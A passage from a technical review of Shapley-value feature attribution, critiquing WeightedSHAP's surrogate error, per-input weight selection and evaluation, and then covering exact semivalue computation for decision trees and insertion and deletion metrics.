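Their estimation algorithm confirms this. For each feature $i$, it draws a random order of the others, adds them to $S$ one at a time, and records $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ at every size. (The printed pseudocode omits the line that adds the next feature to $S$, but the method requires it.) Whatever the order, $S$ starts empty and ends with all 99 others, so the value recorded at size 1 is the same in every repetition, as is the value recorded at size 100.

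The released code does not contain this simulation, and the code works slightly differently. It draws one order of all the features and credits each feature at the position where it enters. The first feature always joins the empty set and the last always joins the other 99, so, as before, drawing the same feature at the same end twice adds no new information.

Algorithms that divide the sampling by size use this. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) describes one that uses $2n+1$ evaluations, or 201 for 100 features, to calculate the smallest and largest sizes exactly before it samples the rest. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) calculates more sizes exactly, working inwards from both ends as far as the evaluation budget allows, and moves the sampling to the middle sizes.

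The number of coalitions is not a good guide to sampling error at the intermediate sizes, however. What matters is how much the contribution varies from one coalition to the next. In the simulation, when feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ of $s$ features, $v$ changes by

$$\Big(x_i - c_s \sum_{k \in S} x_k\Big)\Big(\beta_i + c_{s+1} \sum_{k \notin S \cup \{i\}} \beta_k\Big).$$

The first bracket is the part of $x_i$ that the features in the coalition do not predict. The second is how much the expected prediction changes per unit of that part, through both the feature's own coefficient and the features still absent.

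For an unused feature at $\rho = 0.6$, the standard deviation of this product across coalitions is roughly 2.5 at size 2 and 0.03 at size 50. The average of 25 random draws would have a sampling error of 0.5 at size 2 and 0.006 at size 50, even though there are only 99 coalitions to draw from at size 2. It would have no sampling error at sizes 1 and 100.

Kwon and Zou also kept the sampling error low with a strict stopping rule. They treated the draws as ten parallel sequences and stopped when the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares variation between sequences with variation within them, fell below 1.005 (a common threshold is 1.1). All the draws use the same surrogate, though, so the statistic cannot detect an error in the surrogate.

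### What remains is the surrogate's error

The formula is the reference and there is no sampling at size 100, so the error in $\Delta_{100}$ must come from the surrogate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that random orders give an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, but here they estimate the Shapley value of the surrogate.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which ranks sentences in a language model's input using a trained value function, puts both errors into a single bound. Let the trained function take values between 0 and $R$ and differ from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ on any coalition. After $M$ random orders of $n$ players, all the estimated Shapley values are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

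$$R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2\varepsilon$$

of the truth. Only the first term depends on $M$. The second is $2\varepsilon$ because each contribution is a difference between two values that can each be off by $\varepsilon$. The second part of the proof works for any weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. For $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_d$ it is the only part that applies.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) isolates the same effect in an experiment that adds noise to the value function. On IRIS, a small data set of flower measurements, some methods evaluate every coalition, so their error comes mostly from noise in the values.

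Small errors in $v$ can ruin an estimate of a leave-one-out contribution. In the simulation, $v(S)$ for the full set has a standard deviation of about 14, while a used feature's $\Delta_{100}$ has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Suppose the surrogate's error for nearly complete coalitions has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 1 per cent of the predictions' standard deviation. The surrogate would then explain 99.99 per cent of the predictions' variance. If its errors with and without feature $i$ were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a third of the typical contribution of a used feature and ten times that of an unused one.

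The surrogate probably makes larger absolute errors for small coalitions because its training targets are noisier there. It learns by predicting the model's output from incomplete inputs, and the output still varies with a standard deviation of about 9 when only one feature is known, whereas the full input determines it exactly.

Kwon and Zou's plot for $\rho = 0.6$ also supports this, since the combined relative error is above 7 at every size. At size 1, where true contributions are around 11 times the feature's value, that implies typical errors of several units. Errors that large at size 100 would be far larger than a contribution of 0.57. So $\Delta_{100}$ has the largest relative error, but probably not the largest absolute error.

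### Whether the errors cancel

Averaging over coalitions can also reduce surrogate error if the errors differ from one coalition to the next. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) analyzes how errors in $v$ affect the Shapley value. For a given player, the most heavily weighted errors are those in the values of the full set, the empty set, the player alone and everyone except the player. At the middle sizes, the same total weight is spread over many coalitions, so independent errors largely cancel.

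Suppose the errors are independent, each with variance $\tau^2$. An estimate of $\Delta_j$ that uses all coalitions then has error variance

$$\frac{2\tau^2}{\binom{d-1}{j-1}}.$$

With 100 features, the standard deviation is $1.41\tau$ at sizes 1 and 100 but $0.14\tau$ at size 2. For the Shapley value it is about $0.02\tau$, roughly 70 times smaller than for $\Delta_{100}$.

The experiment shows nothing close to that improvement. A Shapley error of 6.16 corresponds to a typical relative difference of about 0.6 per feature. Independent errors could produce a difference that large only if $\tau$ were around 20, which is more than the standard deviation of the predictions. Most of the surrogate's error must therefore be common to many coalitions.

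For example, a surrogate might overstate the effect of one feature by 0.3 whenever the feature is present. Every $\Delta_j$ for that feature is then 0.3 too high, and so is every weighted average of them. If the surrogate's error instead depends only on coalition size, all features have the same error at each size. In the Shapley value these errors cancel, except for the difference between the surrogate's errors on the full and empty sets, divided by $d$.

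### The error of a weighted average

The choice of size weights involves a similar calculation. Write $\hat\Delta_j = \Delta_j + \varepsilon_j$ for the estimates of one feature's contributions, and let $T$ be the target, the quantity the score is meant to estimate. If the errors $\varepsilon_j$ average to 0 over repeated estimation and have covariance matrix $C$, the mean squared error of the weighted average is

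$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j w_j \hat\Delta_j - T\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(\sum_j w_j \Delta_j - T\Big)^2 + w^\top C w.$$

The first term is squared bias, which comes from using contributions other than the target. The second is the variance of the weighted error, which equals $\sum_j w_j^2 C_{jj}$ plus $2 w_j w_k C_{jk}$ for every pair of sizes.

"Repeated estimation" has to include retraining the surrogate, because drawing new coalitions leaves its errors unchanged. Some errors would recur in every retrained surrogate, for example because the network is too simple. These errors have nonzero means, so $\sum_j w_j \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_j]$ must be added to the bias before squaring. Retraining the surrogate several times gives an estimate of $C$ but does not reveal errors that all the copies share.

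The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors at different sizes are correlated. If all $d$ errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, equal weights give a variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{d}\Big).$$

With 100 sizes this is $0.01\sigma^2$ if the errors are uncorrelated, about $0.5\sigma^2$ if $r = 0.5$, and $0.9\sigma^2$ if $r = 0.9$. Adding more sizes cannot bring it below $r\sigma^2$.

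Suppose there are three coalition sizes with true contributions $\Delta = (1.0, 1.6, 2.0)$. The estimation errors are independent, with variances (0.05, 0.05, 0.60). The target is $\Delta_3$ because we assume the largest coalitions carry the most signal.

| Weights | Expected score | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.53 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
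| (0, 1, 0) | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| (0, 0.74, 0.26) | 1.70 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The last row gives the optimal non-negative weights. Most of the weight goes to size 2, which is close to the target and has a much more accurate estimate. Size 1 is estimated just as accurately, but it is too far from the target to receive any weight. Equal weights give half the error of $\Delta_3$ alone, but still more than size 2 alone.

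If we allowed a negative $w_1$, the error could fall further, to about 0.11, because the increase from size 1 to size 2 helps predict the value at size 3. But a score with a negative weight would violate the monotonicity axiom.

Averaging no longer helps if the surrogate makes the same error at every size. Suppose a single error with variance 0.60 shifts all three estimates together. The variance is then 0.60 for any weights that sum to 1, so averaging only adds bias. Equal weights have a mean squared error of 0.82, and the best choice is $\Delta_3$ alone.

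The formula also doesn't determine the target. If the user wants the Shapley value, the target is 1.53, and in the original example equal weights have no bias and an error of only 0.08. In practice the true contributions are also unknown, so the user has to estimate the bias or instead test the ranking directly, for example with AUP.

### Errors that affect the ranking

A ranking depends on differences between features, so an accurate score for each feature is more than it needs. Let $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ be the covariance matrices of two features' errors across sizes, and $C_{ab}$ the covariances between the errors of one and those of the other. The error in the difference between their scores has variance

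$$w^\top \big(C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab} - C_{ab}^\top\big) w.$$

Errors that move both features' estimates in the same direction cancel in the difference between them. If each feature's $\Delta_3$ had error variance 0.60 and the two errors had correlation 0.9, the difference would have error variance 0.12, compared with 1.20 if the errors were uncorrelated. The contributions estimated at a coalition size can therefore be inaccurate and still rank features well.

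At size $d$, part of the error is shared by construction. Write $e(S)$ for the surrogate's error on coalition $S$ and $N$ for the full set of features. The estimate of $\Delta_d(a)$ is off by $e(N) - e(N \setminus \{a\})$. When we subtract the corresponding error for $b$, $e(N)$ disappears and only

$$e(N \setminus \{b\}) - e(N \setminus \{a\})$$

remains. An error in the value of the full set cannot change the order of the features from most positive to most negative.

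AUP, however, ranks features by absolute value, so a shared error can change the ranking. Suppose two features have true contributions of 0.5 and −0.4, and both estimates are too low by 0.1. The estimates are then 0.4 and −0.5. The difference between them is still 0.9, but the second feature now ranks first.

Taking the value of the full set from the model itself would avoid $e(N)$, but Kwon and Zou's algorithm uses the surrogate for that value too. Yan and colleagues show that using exact values for the full and empty sets tightens one of their worst-case bounds on the total Shapley error by a factor of 50 when there are 100 players.

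The substitution could make the estimate of $\Delta_{100}$ worse. Suppose the surrogate's errors with and without feature $i$ each have variance $\tau^2$ and have correlation $r$. The difference between its two outputs then has error variance $2\tau^2(1-r)$. With the exact value for the full set, the error variance is $\tau^2$, which is lower only if $r < 1/2$. The two inputs differ in one feature out of 100, so the surrogate may well make nearly the same error on both.

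## Tabular data and digit images: learning the weights from a score

Kwon and Zou's method, WeightedSHAP, tries a short list of weightings, scores the ranking each one produces with a user-supplied measure, and keeps the weighting with the best score.

### How WeightedSHAP picks a weighting

The user supplies a trained model, an input $x$, a list of candidate weights and a utility, which is a function that gives a better ranking a higher number. In most of the experiments the utility is minus the AUP. The method has four steps:

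1. Train a surrogate on rows set aside for the purpose.
2. Estimate $\Delta_j(i)$ for every feature and every size from random orders, with the same Gelman–Rubin stopping rule as in the simulation.
3. For each candidate $w$, compute the scores $\sum_j w_j \Delta_j(i)$ and rank the features by absolute score.
4. Compute the utility of each ranking and report the scores that belong to the best one.

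All inputs share one surrogate, but steps 2 to 4 are repeated for each input. Kwon and Zou's algorithm evaluates the utility at a single $x$, so two inputs to the same model can get different weights. Their description of the weights as learned from the data might wrongly suggest one weighting per data set.

The search takes little time because every candidate reuses the same estimates of $\Delta_j$. On a card-fraud data set, estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per input and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds. The search would take a larger share of the time with a utility that needed much more computation than AUP.

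Kwon and Zou say there are 13 candidates, but their printed list has 12: $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_d$ and ten Beta weightings from Beta(16,1) to Beta(1,32), including the Shapley value. The released code also includes Beta(32,1), which makes 13. In every Beta candidate at least one parameter is 1, so the weights steadily fall, steadily rise or stay equal as coalition size grows. Unlike Banzhaf weights, no candidate favours the middle sizes. No candidate has the weights (0, 0.74, 0.26) either, which had the lowest error in the example with three sizes.

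Beta(1, $\beta$) gives $\Delta_d$ a fraction $\beta/(d+\beta-1)$ of the total weight, so even Beta(1,32) gives it only half with 33 features and about a quarter with 93.

The stopping rule is looser in the code than in the paper. The paper's rule checks every feature at every coalition size and stops sampling only when the worst estimate meets the criterion. The code pools each feature's contributions over all sizes before checking them, and it stops after 10,000 orders even if the check fails. A pooled average can stabilize while the separate $\Delta_j$ are still noisy. For example, 2,000 random orders of 93 features put each feature in each position only about 20 times.

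### The tabular experiments

Kwon and Zou tested the method on four regression data sets (abalone, Boston housing, airfoil noise and white wine) and eight classification data sets, one of them synthetic. They kept only the continuous features and took at most 10,000 rows from each data set. The models they explained were boosted trees, which sum many small decision trees fitted one after another. They repeated the regression experiments and four of the classification experiments with linear models. The results come from 50 runs for boosted trees and 30 for linear models.

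They also tripled the number of features. Each new column is a small multiple of the sum of the existing columns, plus random noise:

$$X_{\text{new}} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho(p-1)} \sum_{k=1}^{p} X_k + \text{noise},$$

where $p$ is the current number of columns and $\rho$ their average correlation. The multiplier is the $c_s$ of the earlier simulation, with $s = p$. It keeps the average correlation unchanged, and the new columns carry no information of their own about the outcome. Kwon and Zou wanted data in which many features are correlated and only some matter, and they report that their preprocessing does not affect the main result. Still, two-thirds of the features are now additions that a good model should mostly ignore, and the simulation showed that AUP favours large coalitions when most features are unused. Results on the original columns alone would show how much of the advantage depends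 on the additions.

The surrogate is a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. It had little training data, only a tenth of the full dataset, or at most 1,000 rows. For Boston housing, which has 506 rows, that was about 50 rows with 39 features.

The comparison included the Shapley value and marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), a 2021 method that scores a feature by its largest contribution to any coalition. Kwon and Zou added features from the top of each ranking and tracked both the gap between the partial prediction and the model's own prediction, which AUP sums, and the accuracy of the partial prediction against the true outcome. They measured accuracy by mean squared error for regression and by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for classification. AUC is the chance that a random positive case receives a higher prediction than a random negative one.

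WeightedSHAP had the smallest gap to the prediction on all four regression sets, and with few features it also had the smallest squared error. Kwon and Zou highlight that WeightedSHAP reached a squared error of 0.53 with 10 features on the airfoil data and an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features on the fraud data. The Shapley ranking never reached either figure. On the additional data sets and with linear models, WeightedSHAP's accuracy was better than or comparable to the Shapley value's.

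The airfoil result probably belongs to the white wine data. The Kwon and Zou curve labelled "airfoil" extends to 17 features, but the airfoil data set has 5, or 15 after tripling. The curve's squared errors lie between about 0.55 and 0.8. The airfoil outcome is a sound level in decibels with a variance near 48, so a prediction from one or two features should have a far larger error. The white wine outcome is a quality grade with a variance of about 0.78, which is consistent with the errors on the curve. The other regression labels seem to have shifted in the same way. The mislabelling would not affect the comparison between methods, but it would mean that the 10 features came from a total of 33.

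The fraud AUC may be too high for every method. The released code copies fraud cases at random until the two classes are equally large, and only then splits the rows into training and test sets, so copies of the same case can end up in both.

### Partial predictions that beat the full one

The claim that the Shapley ranking "never" reaches 0.53 is odd, because every ranking ends with the full set of features, where all the curves must meet. Either "never" refers only to the plotted range, which covers about half the features, or 10 chosen features predicted the outcome better than the full set did.

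The second possibility is plausible because the method has access to the model's prediction when it chooses the features. Suppose the prediction is the sum of three independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Someone who always looks at the same feature gets the sign of the sum right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who sees the sum first and can pick a different feature for each input can always find one with the right sign, so they reach 100 per cent using one feature per input.

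The 14 features that give an AUC of 0.995 can differ from case to case, and choosing them requires the full input, so the result doesn't show that a bank could detect fraud by recording only 14 features. The Shapley ranking also depends on the full input and has some of the same advantage. WeightedSHAP has more of it because it compares 13 rankings with the prediction before choosing one.

Errors in the surrogate add to the effect. The code measures the gap between the real model's prediction and the surrogate's partial predictions. If the surrogate is wrong about the full input, some smaller coalition may come closer to the real prediction by chance, and rankings that pass through such coalitions score better in the search.

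### Four handwritten digits

Kwon and Zou also applied the method to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, using a neural network that classifies 98.6 per cent of the test images correctly. They show the top 10 per cent of features for four images, with these AUPs:

| Image | WeightedSHAP | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | 7.45 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 6.34 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 3.15 | 5.81 |

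In one comparison, WeightedSHAP highlights the last stroke of a nine, which distinguishes the digit from a zero, while the Shapley value misses that stroke. In another, the Shapley value marks scattered pixels as evidence against the predicted digit, and WeightedSHAP does not. These examples show clearly how the rankings can differ, but we can't infer from them how often this happens, because Kwon and Zou picked images on which the two AUPs were far apart. A random sample of digits would have been more informative.

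### What the guarantee covers

Kwon and Zou guarantee that WeightedSHAP is never worse than the Shapley value on the chosen utility, because it picks the best-scoring weights from a list that includes the Shapley weights.

The guarantee applies to the utility as the program computes it. With real data, both the ranking and its AUP come from the surrogate, so the ranking with the best estimated AUP may not have the best true AUP. If all 13 candidates have the same true AUP for some input, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the lowest estimate will on average be $1.67s$ below the true AUP. In practice the candidates share most of their errors, which reduces this gap to about $0.53s$ if the correlation is 0.9.

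The guarantee also covers only the total, so a ranking with a lower AUP can still have a larger gap at some number of features, as Kwon and Zou point out. It doesn't cover other measures, such as accuracy against the true outcome, so the results on squared error and AUC are evidence beyond what it ensures.

The three-feature game from the first section shows that a method can get a lower AUP than the Shapley value just by having more attempts. The Shapley value ties features 1 and 2, so its AUP is 5 or 6 depending on how the tie is broken, an average of 5.5. Drawing 13 random orders of the features and keeping the one with the lowest AUP gives 5.09 on average. Random orders do this well only because three features have just six possible orders, and they would do poorly with 33 features. But any method that gets 13 attempts has the same kind of advantage over a method that gets one. It would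 be fairer to compare against the best of 13 slightly shuffled versions of the Shapley ranking.

### Winning on each input without a better weighting

Per-input selection also blurs what the experiments say about equal weights. Suppose that there are only two inputs and three candidate weightings, with these AUPs:

| Weights | Input A | Input B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring small coalitions | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
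| Shapley | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Favouring large coalitions | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Best for each input | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Choosing separately for each input reduces the average from 3 to 2, although the Shapley value is the best single choice. In general, for $n$ inputs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{w} \mathrm{AUP}_w(x_i) \;\le\; \min_{w} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{AUP}_w(x_i).$$

WeightedSHAP reports the left-hand side. Showing that another weighting is better than equal weights for a model requires the right-hand side, which the published comparisons don't include.

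In the simulation with 100 features, the chosen weights seem to have varied between inputs. The standard errors imply that the estimation error had a standard deviation across inputs of about 1.1 for the chosen weighting, compared with 0.4 for the Shapley value and 0.2 for $\Delta_{100}$. If every input had received the same weights, the first figure would probably have been closer to the other two.

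The chosen weights are also weak evidence about which coalition sizes carry signal. In the three-feature game, $\Delta_1$ and every Beta weighting that favours small coalitions rank the features in the same order and so have the same AUP. The printed algorithm keeps the last of the tied candidates and the code keeps the first, so feature 1's score can be anything from just above 3 up to 4, depending on the list of candidates and which tie rule is used.

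Comparing scores between inputs can mislead when the search picks different weights for them. In the simulation at $\rho = 0.6$, if the search picks $\Delta_1$ for one input, a feature that the model ignores and whose value is 1 scores 10.86. If the search picks $\Delta_{100}$ for a second input, a feature with value 1 and a coefficient of 1 scores only 1 when the other features sum to 0. Someone comparing the two scores would conclude that the ignored feature mattered more. Averaging absolute scores over many inputs, a common way to rank features for a whole model, would combine numbers on these different scales.

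Selecting the weights this way also violates the linearity axiom. Because the weights depend on the value function, two models and their average may each get a different weighting, so averaging the models may not average their attributions. The procedure as a whole is therefore not a semivalue, although each set of scores it reports is a semivalue for its own input.

None of this matters much to someone who wants a short list of features that reproduces one particular prediction. A low AUP is itself their goal, so searching for it is reasonable. But they don't need to restrict the search to weighted averages of the $\Delta_j$. They could search over orders directly, for instance by adding at each step the feature that brings the partial prediction closest to the full one, and compare the results.

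### If the user wants a different measure

Kwon and Zou say there is no generally agreed measure of attribution quality. Different tasks call for different rankings, but the Shapley value is the same for every task. In their view, the user should choose the measure and then optimize the weights for it.

They tested this with two other utilities. One, exclusion, removes features from the top of the ranking and adds up how far the prediction moves from its original value, so higher is better. The other works like AUP but replaces absent features with their means instead of averaging over their conditional distribution. WeightedSHAP did substantially better than the Shapley value and MCI in most of these settings.

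The three-feature game shows why one weighting may not serve both inclusion and exclusion:

| Order | Weights that give it | AUP (lower is better) | Exclusion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Favouring small coalitions | 5 | 16 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Beta weights favouring large coalitions | 6 | 17 |

These are the best orders for the two measures. AUP starts from the empty set, and feature 1 has the highest value alone. Exclusion starts from the full set, where removing feature 2 lowers the value by 3 points and removing feature 1 lowers it by 2. The value function is the same in both rows, so the "most informative" coalition size depends on where the measure starts. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found the same conflict in *TreeGrad-Ranker* when they tried per-input selection on decision trees.

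This supports the argument that the weights should fit the task. It doesn't answer the objection about selection, because Kwon and Zou chose the weights anew for each utility. Their additional tests show that the search can adapt to several measures. Choosing the weights by AUP and then evaluating the same rankings by exclusion would show whether improving one measure worsens the other.

### Choosing the weights before the test

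A fairer test would separate the inputs that determine the weights from those that measure the result. On the first group, one would average the utility of each candidate over all inputs and keep a single weighting:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} T(\phi_w; x_i),$$

where $T$ is the utility and $m$ the number of selection inputs. One would then freeze $w^*$, explain new inputs with it, and report the difference from the Shapley value input by input. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some predictions being harder to recover than others.

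Averaging makes the choice more reliable. If the error in comparing two candidates has a standard deviation of 1 on a single input, it falls to 0.1 over 100 independent inputs. Luck can still affect which weighting is chosen, but it can't inflate the reported result, because the new inputs had no part in the choice. The surrogate's mistakes could still carry over from one group of inputs to the other. To guard against that, one could train a second surrogate on different rows and use it only to compute the final AUPs. In the simulation, the exact formula could replace the second surrogate.

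Learning the weights adds a modest amount of computation. Each input used for selection needs one set of estimated contributions, which can be reused for every candidate set of weights, and *One Sample Fits All* (2024) offers an estimator designed to approximate the values for all such weights at once. Once the weights are chosen, explaining a new input requires no search. All scores use the same weights, so they are comparable between inputs and linear in the value function again.

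If the frozen weights beat the Shapley value on new inputs, equal weights are a poor choice for that model and measure. If only per-input selection beats it, the gain comes from the search. An intermediate method would also be worth testing, in which a rule learned on the selection inputs assigns weights based on a property of the input, such as its predicted class.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Kwon and Zou's experiments. The closest independent use on images, *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025), uses one weighting for all inputs. Panda and colleagues trained a neural network to output Beta-weighted scores and tested it on small images from CIFAR10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the classifier's accuracy as they revealed pixels from the highest score down. Their scores beat those of FastSHAP, a similar network trained to output Shapley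 values, by 27 per cent on average. Both methods took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 SVHN images.

Per-input selection cannot explain that gain, since the weights are built into the network before it sees a test image, but selection between weightings might. Panda and colleagues draw their weights from a list of eight Beta weightings and give no rule for choosing among them. If they compared several on the test images and reported the best, the result would be somewhat too favourable, though much less so than with a separate choice for every image. Their training objective also assumes that neighbouring coalition sizes have nearly equal weights, so the network's scores may differ from the exact semivalue. With decision trees, an algorithm can calculate the weighted scores exactly, so the comparison needs neither sampling nor a surrogate.

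## Decision trees: choosing weights when nothing has to be sampled

For a decision tree, an algorithm can compute Beta and Banzhaf scores exactly from the tree, without sampling coalitions or using a surrogate. If two weightings then rank the features differently, it is because they measure different things. Exact computation also removes one argument for averaging over coalition sizes. Kwon and Zou preferred a weighted average to $\Delta_{100}$ partly because it had less estimation error, and exact computation leaves almost no such error to reduce.

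### What a tree does with an unknown feature

A decision tree sends an input through a series of splits, each on one feature, to a leaf that holds the prediction. *TreeGrad-Ranker* computes $v(S)$ with the common path-dependent rule. At a split on a known feature, the rule follows the input. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way.

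Suppose a tree has two yes/no features and predicts 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Each feature is true in half of the training rows, and both are true in 40 per cent. The tree splits on feature 1 first. For an input with both features true, the average prediction is 0.4 with nothing known, 0.8 with feature 1 known, 0.5 with feature 2 known and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.15 for feature 2.

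The true conditional average is 0.8, not 0.5. The rule splits the rows evenly at the root, even though feature 1 is more likely to be true when feature 2 is true. A tree that split on feature 2 first would make the same prediction for every input, but the two features' scores would swap. Every other weighting would also rank the feature at the root first. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) notes that path-dependent scores can differ between equivalent trees in this way. The scores are exact for the tree's own value function, but they still have value-function error for someone who wants true conditional averages.

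### All the weightings from a few gradients

TreeGrad-Shap, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduce in the same paper, starts from the multilinear extension of $v$. This is the average value of a coalition that each feature $j$ joins independently with probability $z_j$:

$$\bar v(z) = \sum_{S} \prod_{j \in S} z_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - z_j)\, v(S).$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is the average amount that feature $i$ adds to such a coalition. If all the probabilities equal $t$, this is the quantity that a semivalue averages over its distribution $\xi$:

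$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t)\, d\xi(t).$$

In the three-feature game, the derivatives are $4 - 2t$, $3$ and $2t$. Their averages over $t$ from 0 to 1 are the Shapley values (3, 3, 1), and their values at $t = 1/2$ are the Banzhaf values. The two agree in this game because each derivative is linear in $t$, and the average of a linear function over an interval is its value at the midpoint.

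For a tree, $\bar v$ has a simple form. Each leaf contributes its prediction, times the share of training rows that reach it, times one factor for each feature on the path to it. In the two-feature tree, only one leaf predicts anything other than 0, so

$$\bar v(z) = 0.4\,(1 + z_1)(1 + 0.25\,z_2).$$

Knowing feature 1 doubles the expected prediction because half of the rows take the right branch at that split. Knowing feature 2 multiplies it by 1.25 because 80 per cent of the rows take the right branch at its split. One pass down the tree multiplies these factors together and one pass back up distributes the products, which gives the derivatives for all features in time proportional to the number of leaves.

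In a tree of depth $D$, each derivative along the line $(t, \dots, t)$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $D - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates polynomials of degree up to $2n - 1$ exactly from their values at $n$ chosen points, so the Shapley values of a tree of depth 20 need 10 gradients. Beta weights with whole-number parameters multiply the polynomial by $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$, which raises its degree, so Beta(16,1) needs 18 gradients for the same tree. Any milder Beta weighting of this kind can be computed from the same 18 gradients with a different weighted sum.

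Wettenstein and colleagues derive the same algorithm in a different way and find that 8 points are enough for Shapley values in practice, even in very deep trees. More points would improve the scores by less than the rounding error of the single-precision numbers in which they return them. Their version is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees.

### Rounding error

Even exact formulas are subject to rounding errors, because computers store each number to about 16 digits. Linear TreeShap, an algorithm from 2022, also computes Shapley values with polynomials, but it inverts a matrix that can magnify these errors. The matrix's condition number, which bounds the magnification, exceeds 100,000 at a tree depth of 20.

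Li and colleagues measured the effect on trees trained on advertising-click data with 11 features. That gives only 2,048 coalitions, so they could compute the true Shapley values by going through all of them. They varied tree depth and averaged the error over five inputs. Linear TreeShap's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of TreeGrad-Shap.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in ensembles with trees up to 100 levels deep. Shapley values must add up to a known total, a property called efficiency, so the paper checks each algorithm's sums against that total. At depth 100, the sums from Linear TreeShap were off by $10^{186}$ or more, and those from the original SHAP algorithm by about $10^9$. The new method's sums were off by at most $10^{-13}$. Other weightings lack this check because their scores have no fixed total, so someone comparing weightings with an unstable algorithm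 could mistake rounding error for a difference in signal.

### Insertion and deletion scores

AUP asks how closely the top features reproduce the prediction. Insertion and deletion ask how far they raise it. Both rank features from most positive to most negative, not by absolute value. With $S_k^+$ for the top $k$ features and $S_k^-$ for the bottom $k$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(S_k^+), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(S_k^-).$$

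A high insertion score means the top-ranked features raise the output quickly, and a low deletion score means the output stays low when only the lowest-ranked features are present.

In the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 has the best insertion score, 5.33, and a deletion score of 4. The order 2, 1, 3 has an insertion score of 5 and the best deletion score, 3.67. As with AUP and exclusion, different weights are best for the two measures.

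The difference between insertion and AUP matters when some features lower the predicted probability. If the full input gives a class a probability of 0.1 and a few features alone give it 0.5, the excess of 0.4 counts as an error under AUP but raises the insertion score.

### Nine data sets and two measures

Li and colleagues trained single decision trees and boosted models of five trees each on nine data sets from the public repository OpenML. Six data sets were for classification and three for regression, with 32 to 308 features. The single trees were 10 to 50 levels deep and had 166 to 408,461 leaves. For each model, the researchers explained 200 random test inputs with the Banzhaf value and nine Beta weightings from Beta(16,1) to Beta(1,16). For every input, they picked the Beta weighting with the best insertion score, the one with the best deletion score, and the one with the largest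 difference between the two scores.

The best weighting for insertion was often not the best for deletion. Estimation error cannot explain this, because the scores were exact up to rounding. The results don't show which single weighting would do best across inputs, because Li and colleagues chose the weights separately for each input, as in WeightedSHAP, and published curves without a table of scores.

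Their curves also show how far insertion can depart from the prediction on the full input. For classification, they explained either the class that the tree predicted or a randomly chosen other class. On the first three data sets they plot, the tree gives the other class an average probability below about 0.2 on the full input, but the highest insertion curves for that class peak at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. A ranking that scores well here has identified features that support a class the tree does not predict from the full input.

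### What a linear score cannot detect

Li and colleagues then ask whether any weighting can be relied on for these measures. They combine insertion and deletion into one goal, which is to find a set $S$ that gives a high output by itself and leaves a low output when only the other features are present:

$$D(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the full set of features. The link between this goal and the two scores is something they observed in experiments, not a theorem.

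Their first proposition covers every attribution method whose scores are linear in $v$, which includes all semivalues. If there are more than three features, there are two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ for which the scores cannot reliably show which has the larger $D$. For any test that uses only the scores, the worst-case probability of being right when $S_1$ has the larger $D$ and the worst-case probability of being right when it doesn't sum to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves.

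The reason is compression. A value function on 20 features has 1,048,576 values, and an attribution reduces them to 20. Many different value functions must therefore have identical scores. With four features, for example, one can change $v$ as follows without changing any Shapley value:

| Coalitions | Change in $v$ |
|---|---|
| {1,2} | +4 |
| {3,4} | −4 |
| {1}, {2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | −1 |
| {3}, {4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | +1 |

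The change raises $D(\{1,2\})$ by 4 and leaves $D(\{1,3\})$ as it was. Reversing all the signs lowers $D(\{1,2\})$ by 4 instead. Neither change affects the Shapley values, so if the two sets were equally good before, we cannot tell from the Shapley values which is better now. Either change would alter the Banzhaf values, but some others would not.

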